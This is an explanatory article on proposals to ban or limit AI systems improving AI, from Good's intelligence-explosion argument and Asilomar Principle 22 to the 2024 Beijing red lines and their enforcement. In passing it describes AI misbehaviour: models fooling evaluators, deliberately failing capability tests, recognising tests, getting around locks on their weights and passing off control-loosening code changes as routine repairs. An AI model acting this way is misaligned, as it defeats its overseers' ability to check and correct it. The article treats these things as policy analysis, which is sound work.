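# Proposed bans on AI systems improving AI, from the Asilomar principles to the 2026 UK bill

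## What it means for AI to improve AI, and what a red line is

Proposed bans on AI systems improving AI would stop or limit the use of AI to build more capable AI. Scientists and campaigners have put forward such rules since 2017, in forms ranging from one line in a list of principles to a draft law. They worry about a feedback loop in which an AI system that is good at AI research helps build a better system, which is better still at the research, until people can no longer follow or control the newest systems. The same loop attracts AI companies because it could bring medical cures and new technologies years sooner.

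### How an AI model gets better

The systems at issue are mostly large AI models like those behind chatbots. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A computer sets the weights during training. It feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data, compares the model's guesses with the data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each comparison. Developers then train the model further on narrower tasks, such as following instructions, and test it before release. One large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies.

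A laboratory that wants a better model can buy more computing power ("compute"). It can also improve the data, the algorithms (the procedures by which the model learns), the code that runs those algorithms on thousands of chips, or the tests that show which changes helped. Chan and colleagues call these improvements software advances. They matter for the loop because they are quick. A laboratory can use an improved model in its next round of research almost at once, whereas new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

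AI can do some of the work at each step. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own training data by attempting a problem many times. An automatic checker marks the successful attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to them. AI can also improve algorithms. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to a procedure and an automatic evaluation scores them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AlphaEvolve has improved infrastructure relevant to AI development.

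The clearest measurements come from code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training.

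Testing is the difficult step, because a loop with a bad evaluator improves the wrong thing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found throughout that models trained on their own output get better where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and get worse results where no program can. Some models also learn to fool the evaluator.

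People still choose the goals. According to Anthropic, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment and writes over 80 percent of the code the company merges, but it remains well behind them at judging which problems are worth working on.

### A scale of AI involvement

"AI improving AI" therefore covers very different arrangements. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, sorts them into five levels by how much people leave to the machine.

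| Level | Who does what | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic assistance | People direct and carry out the work; AI helps with single steps | A programmer accepts a suggested line of code |
| 2. Partial automation | AI runs a procedure that people have laid down; people handle the exceptions | A model runs a fixed set of tests on every new version and writes up the results |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | AI manages routine work and adapts it; people approve the decisions that matter | An agent finds out why a training run crashed and an engineer approves the repair |
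| 4. High autonomy | AI plans, carries out and revises the work within goals and limits that people set | Agents design and run every experiment on a question that researchers chose |
| 5. Full autonomy | AI also picks the goals and coordinates improvement across all stages | A model designs, trains and tests its successor, which then does the same |

Level 5 is the closed loop. Anthropic's timeline of its own work runs from chatbots that wrote short snippets (2023 to 2025) to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents (2026), and it dates the closed loop "20XX?".

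An Anthropic experiment shows how far level 4 can go. A group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

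Tasks within one laboratory can be at different levels, so a rule that names a level would have to apply task by task. ZGCM-1 contributors rated their own tasks from level 2 to level 4, and saw more room for autonomy in operating tasks than in design.

Chen and colleagues sort the same field into three groups by who checks the changes. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic test approves changes, while people audit the results and decide on release. In the third, nobody checks. Nearly all the published work they surveyed falls in the second group. They add that outsiders can see the most advanced practice, inside the leading companies, only through what those companies choose to publish.

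*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: AI can assist research, better AI makes that assistance better, and the process can keep itself going. Evidence for the first does not establish the two stronger claims.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of the loop is older than any machine that could take part in it. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With the reasoning filled in as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled it in, the argument runs:

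1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than any person.
3. People were able to design this machine. A better designer can go beyond what people can design, and so can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so can each one after it. Machine intelligence runs away from human intelligence in an "intelligence explosion".

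Good saw this as a reason to hurry. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers now usually call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

The disputed step is the fourth, which requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it both the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to resist it. If a 10 percent gain allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on by halves, the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21 percent better than where they started. If every generation instead adds 10 percent, fifty generations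 multiply the starting level by more than a hundred. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that shrinking gains are more likely because good ideas become harder to find.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point using a number modelled on reproduction. When the number is above 1, each gain in research ability yields further gains faster than the remaining problems get harder, so improvement sustains itself, whereas below 1 it fades. On this account, the danger point depends on the whole research process, not on a particular level of machine intelligence. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

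Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require general intelligence. Programming ability would be enough, provided that systems better at programming build systems that are better still, and that their other abilities improve along with their programming. In principle, the process could begin with a system well below human level overall, so a ban that takes effect only once a machine matches human ability might come too late.

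### Red lines and three kinds of ban

Chalmers concludes that the explosion follows "absent defeaters", and his defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A ban is active prevention, and its advocates often call it a red line. A red line is a limit on AI that its proposers want nobody to cross under any circumstances, and they usually want it set by international agreement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions. It argues that developers should prove beforehand that a system will not cross the line, because a fine after an irreversible loss of control deters nobody.

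Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other members of an expert council listed what a good red line needs in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, published in March 2025. The forbidden behaviour should be clear enough to measure, its harm should be severe and obvious, and the line should apply in all places and at all times. AI improving AI is hard to define that clearly. The OECD essay recommends that drafters identify one case that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely not, then narrow the grey area between them. For AI improving AI, the accepted line of code and the closed loop are natural choices for those two cases, and nearly everything that laboratories do lies between them.

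Where the line falls also depends on what sort of thing it forbids. Traffic law has an example of each sort.

A capability ban forbids building or running a system that can do a certain thing, whether or not it ever does it. For example, if a rule says a moped must be unable to exceed 45 kilometres an hour, an owner who always rides slowly still breaks it if the moped can go faster. Applied to AI, such a ban forbids any system that could improve AI. Inspectors can test for this ability before anyone is harmed, but the ability to write good AI code is hard to separate from the ability to write good code in general, so the ban may also cover useful products.

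A ban on an activity forbids doing it, regardless of what a system is capable of. A speed limit, for example, allows a car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour to drive past a school, as long as it goes slowly. The AI equivalent allows capable models to exist but forbids using them to develop their successors. This keeps useful products available, but someone has to monitor what happens inside laboratories, which still have the means to break the rule.

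A ban on an outcome forbids a result by any method. A rule against causing a crash, for example, applies equally to drivers who are speeding, drunk or reading a message. The AI counterpart forbids producing superintelligence, whether people or machines do the research. Its weakness is that superintelligence may arrive with little notice. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes a warning that extreme intelligence explosions may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. An outcome ban therefore needs an earlier warning sign, such as a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

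### What "self" refers to

Many of the proposals speak of AI systems improving themselves, and the word "self" can point to at least three things.

A model can edit itself, usually by changing its harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and turns it into an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that *ReSI* (2026) describes, repeatedly modifies its own code and checks each change on coding tests, and the model's weights can stay the same throughout.

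A model can also train a successor. The old model does not improve, so the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to the line of models. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in this sense, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

Many copies of one model can also work on a laboratory's next model. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times more according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. A company that has trained a model can therefore run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI systems do AI research at expert level for today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ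 thousands. In this arrangement the laboratory as a whole improves, people and machines together, rather than any single copy improving itself, and people may still be choosing the goals. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly treats the "self" in "self-improvement" as purely structural, meaning only that the process refers back to itself.

A ban on self-editing alone would cover an agent that tidies its own instructions but not the million copies, which come much closer to Good's loop. A ban on every way AI can improve AI would cover ordinary training on data that a model wrote. A system can also change without improving, or improve without that leading to further improvement. *ReSI* reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better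 at improving the next.

Self-improvement, broadly defined, covers all three arrangements. It means that an AI system raises its own abilities or builds a new system at least as able as itself. Self-improvement is recursive when each improved system makes the next improvement. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that make AI systems better, at any level of the scale and whichever model benefits.

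### Four questions for every text

A proposal can sound absolute and still leave most of this open. Four questions bring out what it amounts to.

1. **What does it forbid?** The answer should identify a capability, an activity or an outcome, the sense of "self", and the point on the scale where the ban begins.
2. **What does it except?** The OECD essay's own example is an AI system copying or improving itself "without human approval". Everything then hangs on what counts as approval. An engineer who reads each change and a director who signs off a year's programme both approve something.
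3. **Whom does it bind?** Russell and his co-authors distinguish unacceptable uses, which are the fault of a person, from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must never show even on request. A researcher who orders a model to train its successor falls under a rule on uses. A model that starts doing so unprompted falls under a rule on behaviours, and the duty lands on whoever designed it. Treaties bind neither of them directly, only states.
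4. **Who enforces it?** Before release, a regulator can require registration, a licence or a certificate. After a breach, courts and agencies can impose fines or liability. Somebody also has to decide when to step in, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to draft such rules with developers and governments, starts from the admission that no consensus exists on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

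## The 2017 Asilomar principle: controls on self-improvement, not a ban

One of the earliest rules on recursive self-improvement came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs, economists, lawyers and philosophers to agree on how people should develop AI, and they adopted 23 principles. Principle 22 would let laboratories pursue recursive self-improvement under controls.

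### Drafting and signatures

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the views they found on how to manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles. They surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the draft heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, adding some principles, rewriting others and sometimes producing rival versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version, and at least 90 percent of them supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

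It is unclear how many people that was, because the institute's account gives only the percentage. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) puts attendance at almost 1,000, a surprisingly large number for an invitation-only meeting.

A 90 percent threshold favours wording that people can support for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed despite his concerns about Principle 19, which warns against assuming upper limits on AI. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, and that it distracted from job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed, took the same principle to mean that people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible.

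GeekWire, a technology news site, counted more than 800 signatories in January 2017 and remarked that Principles 22 and 23 sounded as if they could inspire science-fiction plots. The total later reached 5,720, made up of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, according to the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). Signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple also endorsed the list, so some of the people who would have to follow the principles had signed them. Each signature covers the whole list, so it does not show what the signatory thought of Principle 22.

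### Principle 22, clause by clause

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) applies to AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate", so whether it covers a system depends on the developer's purpose. It clearly covers the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that rewrites its own code. It might not cover a general coding model, even one that was very good at building its successor, because the developer designed the model to write software. Yet Chalmers's point that programming ability alone could start an intelligence explosion applies to such models.

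The principle covers self-replication as well as recursive self-improvement. A self-replicating system copies itself, as a computer worm does, without necessarily improving. The principle does not clearly cover a laboratory that uses a million copies of one model to develop the next. The laboratory makes the copies, so the model is not replicating itself, and whether it is improving "itself" depends on whether the next model counts as the same system.

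Principle 22 narrows the rule to cases that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". "Quality" seems to go with self-improvement and "quantity" with self-replication. The word "could" extends the rule to systems that have not yet improved at all, which makes sense for a precaution but requires someone to forecast what a system will do. The principle also doesn't define "rapidly". If each generation of a system is 10 percent better than the one before, the system improves by 10 percent in a year when a generation takes a year, but about 140-fold when a generation takes a week.

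Systems that meet these conditions "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This wording is firmer than that of most of the principles, since only Principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must" and the others generally use "should". But the principle does not specify who must impose the measures, what they are, or who checks them. If two laboratories had agents that design, train and test their own successors, one might cut its computers off from the internet, admit outside inspectors and keep the ability to stop the run at any moment, while the other only had a manager read a weekly summary. Both could claim to comply, and the principle provides no standard for judging their claims.

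Principle 22 therefore bans no capability, activity or outcome. A laboratory could comply with it while running even the fully closed loop, in which AI also picks the goals. The principle is voluntary, and no authority enforces it.

Bartosch and colleagues, writing for the Federation of German Scientists, expected that people would at some point be unable to follow the self-improvement of a strong AI, one with a general ability to learn, because people learn more slowly than it does. They would then be unable to correct it. If this is right, nobody could exercise the strict control that Principle 22 demands when it matters most, and a strict reader would have to treat the principle as a ban from that point on. Bartosch and colleagues offered this as a starting hypothesis and did not test it. They concluded that safeguards have to be complete before strong AI exists, whenever that happens.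 In their view, the Asilomar principles accept the kind of risk that governments already try to prevent unconditionally in the case of nuclear war.

Principle 23 covers superintelligence, the possible end point of recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation. This condition on its purpose makes sense only if people may build it. A developer who followed Principles 22 and 23 could use recursive self-improvement under strict controls to reach a superintelligence that served everyone. The closest the list comes to a right of refusal is Principle 16, under which humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems.

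### California's resolutions

The principles came closest to official status in California. According to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018), the state Assembly adopted a resolution supporting them in June 2018, and the Senate did so on 30 August by 39 votes to 0. This was a concurrent resolution, which only states the Legislature's position. Such resolutions need no signature from the governor and do not have the force of law, as Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* explains. The Future of Life Institute called the resolution legislation in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but the institute has acknowledged that the principles create no enforceable policies.

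Lawmakers tried again in 2023 with ACR 96, a nearly identical resolution. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0, but it went to a Senate committee on 23 August and got no further. The California Legislature's *AJR 6* (2023), another resolution, would have urged the federal government to impose a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It cited the Asilomar principles among its reasons, and it also failed.

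*ACR 96* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the first of these, described the principles as a framework for ethical AI. It stated that the measure did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, but Principle 21 names "catastrophic or existential risks". The unanimous votes are therefore weak evidence that legislators had considered self-improvement.

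### Who should write the rules

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace the Asilomar method to a 1975 meeting of biologists at the same place. A year earlier, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues had called for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. At Asilomar, about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, worked out containment rules that would allow the research to restart. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health wrote those rules into its guidelines for funding such research.

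Blue and Hogan object that this method lets the people who develop a technology, and may profit from it, decide what counts as a risk, so the public and its regulators can only react. Some of the biologists reached a similar view at a follow-up meeting in 2000, which many organisers of the original conferences attended. Participants concluded that the model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Commercial interests in AI were at least as strong in 2017.

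Hibbard, who was invited to the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles for a related reason. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he argued that unless developers had to disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities fairly. He thought governments could find undeclared systems by their heavy use of processors, network bandwidth and electricity.

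The Future of Life Institute defends its invitation-only conferences by arguing that meetings of experts from industry and academia improve common understanding. The guest list extended beyond industry, and all three co-founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or joined panels (CSER, 2017). Principle 3 calls for exchange between researchers and policymakers, so the principles do not rule out government regulation. Berg credited the success of the 1975 Asilomar meeting to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with.

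Berg's defence does not carry over well to AI. The biologists had stopped the risky experiments while they talked, and afterwards a public funder could make its money conditional on their rules. The AI researchers had no moratorium in 2017, and no funder had that power over private laboratories. The format is still in use, though. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate set of principles, drawn up after a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in April 2026.

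### The texts of 2018 to 2023

Four prominent texts appeared between the Asilomar principles and 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took up self-improvement. None of them made self-improvement the subject of a rule. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, wanted governments to adopt its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) in national law and international agreements. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, and a one-sentence open statement on extinction followed in May. IDAIS, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, issued a statement that October (IDAIS, 2023).

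| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines, termination clause (October 2018) | Institutions that have set up an AI system | Shut it down | Once human control is no longer possible |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | All AI laboratories | Stop training for at least six months | If the new system would be more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | No trigger |
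| Oxford statement (October 2023) | Governments and developers | Shut the system down, with all its copies | If it crosses a red line, which governments have yet to define |

The termination clause in the Universal Guidelines would apply to any system that had escaped control, including a self-improving one. A September 2018 draft on the website of EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, required an institution to terminate a system if the institution "will lose control" of it. In the final version, the duty begins when control "is no longer possible". This change matters for a system that is improving itself quickly, because by then the institution may also have lost the means to switch it off.

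The pause letter drew on Asilomar's Principle 20, not Principle 22. Blue and Hogan recount that it came out one week after GPT-4 and quoted Principle 20, which says that people should plan for advanced AI and manage it with care equal to its importance. The letter complained that this was not happening. Its proposed limit depended on how powerful the next model would be, whether people or AI did the research. It would therefore have stopped a laboratory whose AI was designing a stronger successor, but allowed AI to do any amount of research on smaller models.

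The extinction statement compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war but contains no specific proposals, so the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without changing anything in their laboratories.

*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes the first IDAIS meeting, which FAR.AI organised with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The participants asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability and independent audits of the most advanced ones. They also wanted developers to show regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross "clear red lines". This would place the burden of proving safety, which Principle 22 left unassigned, on developers. The participants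 warned that future systems may escape human control altogether, but they did not list self-improvement, or anything else, as a red line.

### From controls to prohibition

Bengio and Russell signed the Asilomar principles and, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, later convened the Oxford meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao signed the Oxford statement and then, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Beijing statement of March 2024, which would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human approval. The Future of Life Institute's position changed more. It coordinated the Asilomar principles, which assume superintelligence may be built, but in 2025 it called for a prohibition on building it.

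Most of the reasons they gave concern the failure of voluntary restraint. The pause letter said that nobody was planning adequately. The Oxford statement added that users could easily bypass developers' safety filters, that competition was reckless, and that governments could not see emerging risks. In February 2026 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that public safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to put red lines into law.

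Bengio's emphasis also changed. In 2017 he said one of the greatest dangers was that people would handle AI irresponsibly or use it for personal gain, and he recommended a more equal society. In 2023 the participants at the meeting he helped convene warned that AI could escape human control altogether.

These reasons may also explain the new attention to self-improvement, but this is an inference, since none of the 2023 statements discusses Principle 22. A change in who was involved may be part of the explanation. In 2017 the organisers sought 90% agreement at a meeting that included people from the leading laboratories. All four conveners at Oxford held university posts, so they could more easily ask for rules that companies would dislike.

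## The 2024 Beijing statement: no self-improvement without human approval

The scientists who met near Oxford in October 2023 asked governments to define red lines but suggested none themselves. Just over four months later, participants in the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, in Beijing, proposed five. The first would stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval and assistance. Asilomar's Principle 22 would let a laboratory run a self-improving system as long as it kept the system under strict control. The Beijing red line starts from a prohibition and allows an exception, which makes it hard to reconcile with Principle 22.

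### The meeting and its signatories

The Safe AI Forum, a project of FAR.AI, hosted the meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024 with the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research institute. According to FAR.AI's own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants discussed on the first day how to safely develop artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people) and agreed on the statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai.

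FAR.AI reports that the officials, whom it does not name, "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' description of a private conversation. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* treats the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November to start talks on AI safety, so the Chinese government had a reason to listen. But no government signed the statement or committed to carrying it out.

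IDAIS's page on all the dialogues, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists 24 signatories of the Beijing statement. They include the four scientists who started the series (Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang) and Geoffrey Hinton, whose name is not on the Oxford statement. Hinton, Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The governance specialists included Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, includes UK government officials among the signatories, but IDAIS's list does not.

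Several signatories ran or worked for Chinese companies that build AI, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta signed, though these companies were the closest to achieving self-improvement. Research leaders at the big American companies had endorsed a principle at Asilomar that allowed self-improvement. The Beijing statement was the first prominent text to restrict it more firmly. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the next two statements.

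Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended and signed, described "remarkable agreement" on the lines that humanity must never cross, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). The agreement was remarkable mainly because it spanned the geopolitical divide between China and the West. The participants had come to a meeting about extreme risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

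### Five lines and three kinds of ban

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents its list of five red lines as incomplete, and the signatories promised to add to it at later dialogues. The lines do not all forbid the same kind of thing.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, unless people approve and assist | Capability, with an exception |
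| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Activity |
| Assisting weapon development | Make people substantially better able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Mostly outcome |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Capability |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four lines | Capability |

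The power-seeking line covers what a system does, while the lines on improvement, cyberattacks and deception cover what it is able to do. This difference suggests that the drafters chose "able to" deliberately, though it is not strong evidence, since they agreed on the whole text within two days and may not have weighed every verb.

### What counts as improving "itself"

The line applies to every AI system, however small, whereas Principle 22 covered only systems "designed to" improve themselves, and only where the improvement could be rapid. Under the Beijing line, an agent that rewrites its own instructions and becomes 1 percent better at a test has improved itself, even if its developer did not intend it to. Regulators would not have to predict how fast a system might improve, but they would have far more systems to deal with.

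The line covers both copying and improving, which require very different abilities. A system that can run commands on the computer holding its weights can copy them much as a person copies any large file. Improvement takes research skill, data and a great deal of computing power, so a system could cross the line by copying itself long before it could train anything.

The line's second sentence extends it to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". On its own, "improve itself" might cover only a model that edits its own weights or code. The second sentence adds models that train a successor without changing themselves. This case matters most for an intelligence explosion, and Principle 22 left unclear whether it was covered.

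A system can cross the line without producing anything better than itself, because building a system of "similar" ability is enough. This makes sense as a precaution. A system that can build its equal unaided has shown most of the skill it would need to build its superior, and testers would find it hard to certify that a new model was equal to the old one and not slightly better. The line therefore also covers some work that nobody would ordinarily call improvement.

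The statement does not cover the creation of much weaker systems. A large model could train hundreds of small, specialised models without anyone's approval, as long as none came near its own abilities. But it is unclear how to compare abilities. A language model that writes a chess program has created something far better than itself at chess. The drafters presumably meant overall ability, but IDAIS specifies no measure, and one AI system is often much better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

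The line also refers to one AI system at a time. When many copies of a model share the research for the next one, they create the successor together, but no single copy does. A regulator could treat the copies as one system, which would fit the purpose of the rule, but the text does not settle this. It also does not clearly cover a tool like AlphaEvolve, which can improve one step in training a different model without creating a new AI system.

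### What "explicit human approval and assistance" requires

The exception requires explicit approval, so a system can't go ahead just because nobody objected within an hour. The approval must also come from a human, not another AI. But any human seems to be enough, whether an engineer at the laboratory or a thief who had stolen the model. The line is aimed at systems that act on their own, and people who deliberately order a dangerous improvement could satisfy the approval condition.

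How often the human has to approve makes a big difference. If an agent proposed 500 changes to its own software in a week, a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 42 hours, a full working week. A director who instead approved the whole programme on Monday morning, before anyone knew what the changes would be, would also have given explicit approval.

The words "and assistance" close part of this gap. Approval can be just a signature, after which AI does everything, whereas assistance means that people contribute to the work. Because the rule requires both, a fully closed loop, in which AI picks the goals and builds each successor alone, would break it even if every director of the company had approved. The rule is therefore stricter than its usual summary, "no self-improvement without human approval".

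Requiring human assistance also limits speed. If each round of improvement needs a day of human work, there can be no more than one round a day, however fast the machines become. Good's intelligence explosion depends on people dropping out of the process, which this condition would prevent.

How much protection this gives depends on how much human help counts as assistance, and IDAIS sets no minimum. If supplying the chips and pressing the start button is enough, the condition adds almost nothing. If people must do a substantial share of the research, the condition would also cover systems well short of the closed loop, such as agents that plan and run all the experiments on a question that researchers have chosen.

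### Three ways to read the line

The statement combines a limit on what a system "should be able to" do with a requirement for approval, which applies to acts rather than abilities. A system that can improve itself without help can still do so even if nobody has approved it, much as a person without a driving licence may still know how to drive. This combination can be read in at least three ways, with different consequences for a developer.

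The strictest reading takes "able to" literally and emphasises "assistance", so an AI system must lack the skill to improve itself alone. To test this, evaluators could put a model in a sealed environment with computers, data and the usual software, give it no help, and see whether it produced a model as good as itself. If it did, the developer would have broken the rule by building it, even if the model would never attempt this outside the test. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* supports this reading, since it summarises the proposal as a prohibition on developing systems that can autonomously improve. Like other capability bans, this one would rule out useful products, and it would rule out more of them as models became better at programming.

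On a looser reading, "able to" means roughly "allowed to". Developers could build a model capable of improving itself, but the model must not do so unless people approve and take part. Bengio's remark to the Financial Times is consistent with this reading, because he spoke of lines that no powerful AI system should "cross". The line would then ban an activity, and a system would breach it only by improving itself without permission. By then, people might be unable to correct it.

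The third possibility is that "able" describes the system together with its surroundings. A bank clerk knows how to turn a key but cannot open a vault that also needs the manager's key. A model might have all the necessary skill but no access to its own weights or to enough chips until a person granted it. Human approval would then make the improvement possible. Under this reading, every word of the line has a function, and a laboratory could follow the line most easily without giving up capable models.

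The weakness of this reading is that it depends on the locks. A model that found a way around them would have crossed the line without learning anything new. The reading would also heavily restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer that has published the weights no longer controls where or how the model runs. A developer could keep a model skilled at AI research behind locks and comply, but could not publish its weights.

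The statement does not specify which of the three readings is correct. This mattered little while AI systems needed a great deal of human help with research, because all three readings gave the same answer. They give different answers once a model can do most of the research.

### Why the deception line supports this one

The last of the five lines would forbid systems that can consistently cause their designers or regulators to misunderstand the system's "likelihood or capability" to cross the other four. Because it covers both what a system can do and what it tends to do, it supports the improvement line on any of the three readings.

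Each reading relies on information that a deceptive system could corrupt. Under the strict reading, evaluators need to know whether a model has the skill, and a model could hide it by deliberately failing the test. Under the others, people need to know what they are approving, but a model might present a change to its code as a routine repair when the change loosened the controls on it. The engineer who accepted the change would have explicitly approved it, and perhaps even helped make it, so the change would comply with the rule while defeating its purpose.

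The word "consistently" allows for occasional misunderstandings, which every complicated machine causes. Repeated tests can deal with those. If a model hid an ability at random in half of its tests, ten independent tests would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of revealing it. But if the model recognised tests and hid the ability every time, repeating them would not reveal it.

This is circular, because a developer needs a test that the system cannot deceive in order to show that it cannot deceive its evaluators. The signatories recommended mathematical proofs as one kind of evidence. Proofs would avoid this problem because they would rest on how the system works rather than on how it behaves when observed.

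### The enforcement roadmap

The second half of the statement is an enforcement plan addressed mainly to governments. IDAIS first recommends that each country immediately require developers to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. A government would then know which advanced systems existed within its borders and could limit their distribution or stop their operation. The red lines themselves apply to every system, including those below the registration thresholds.

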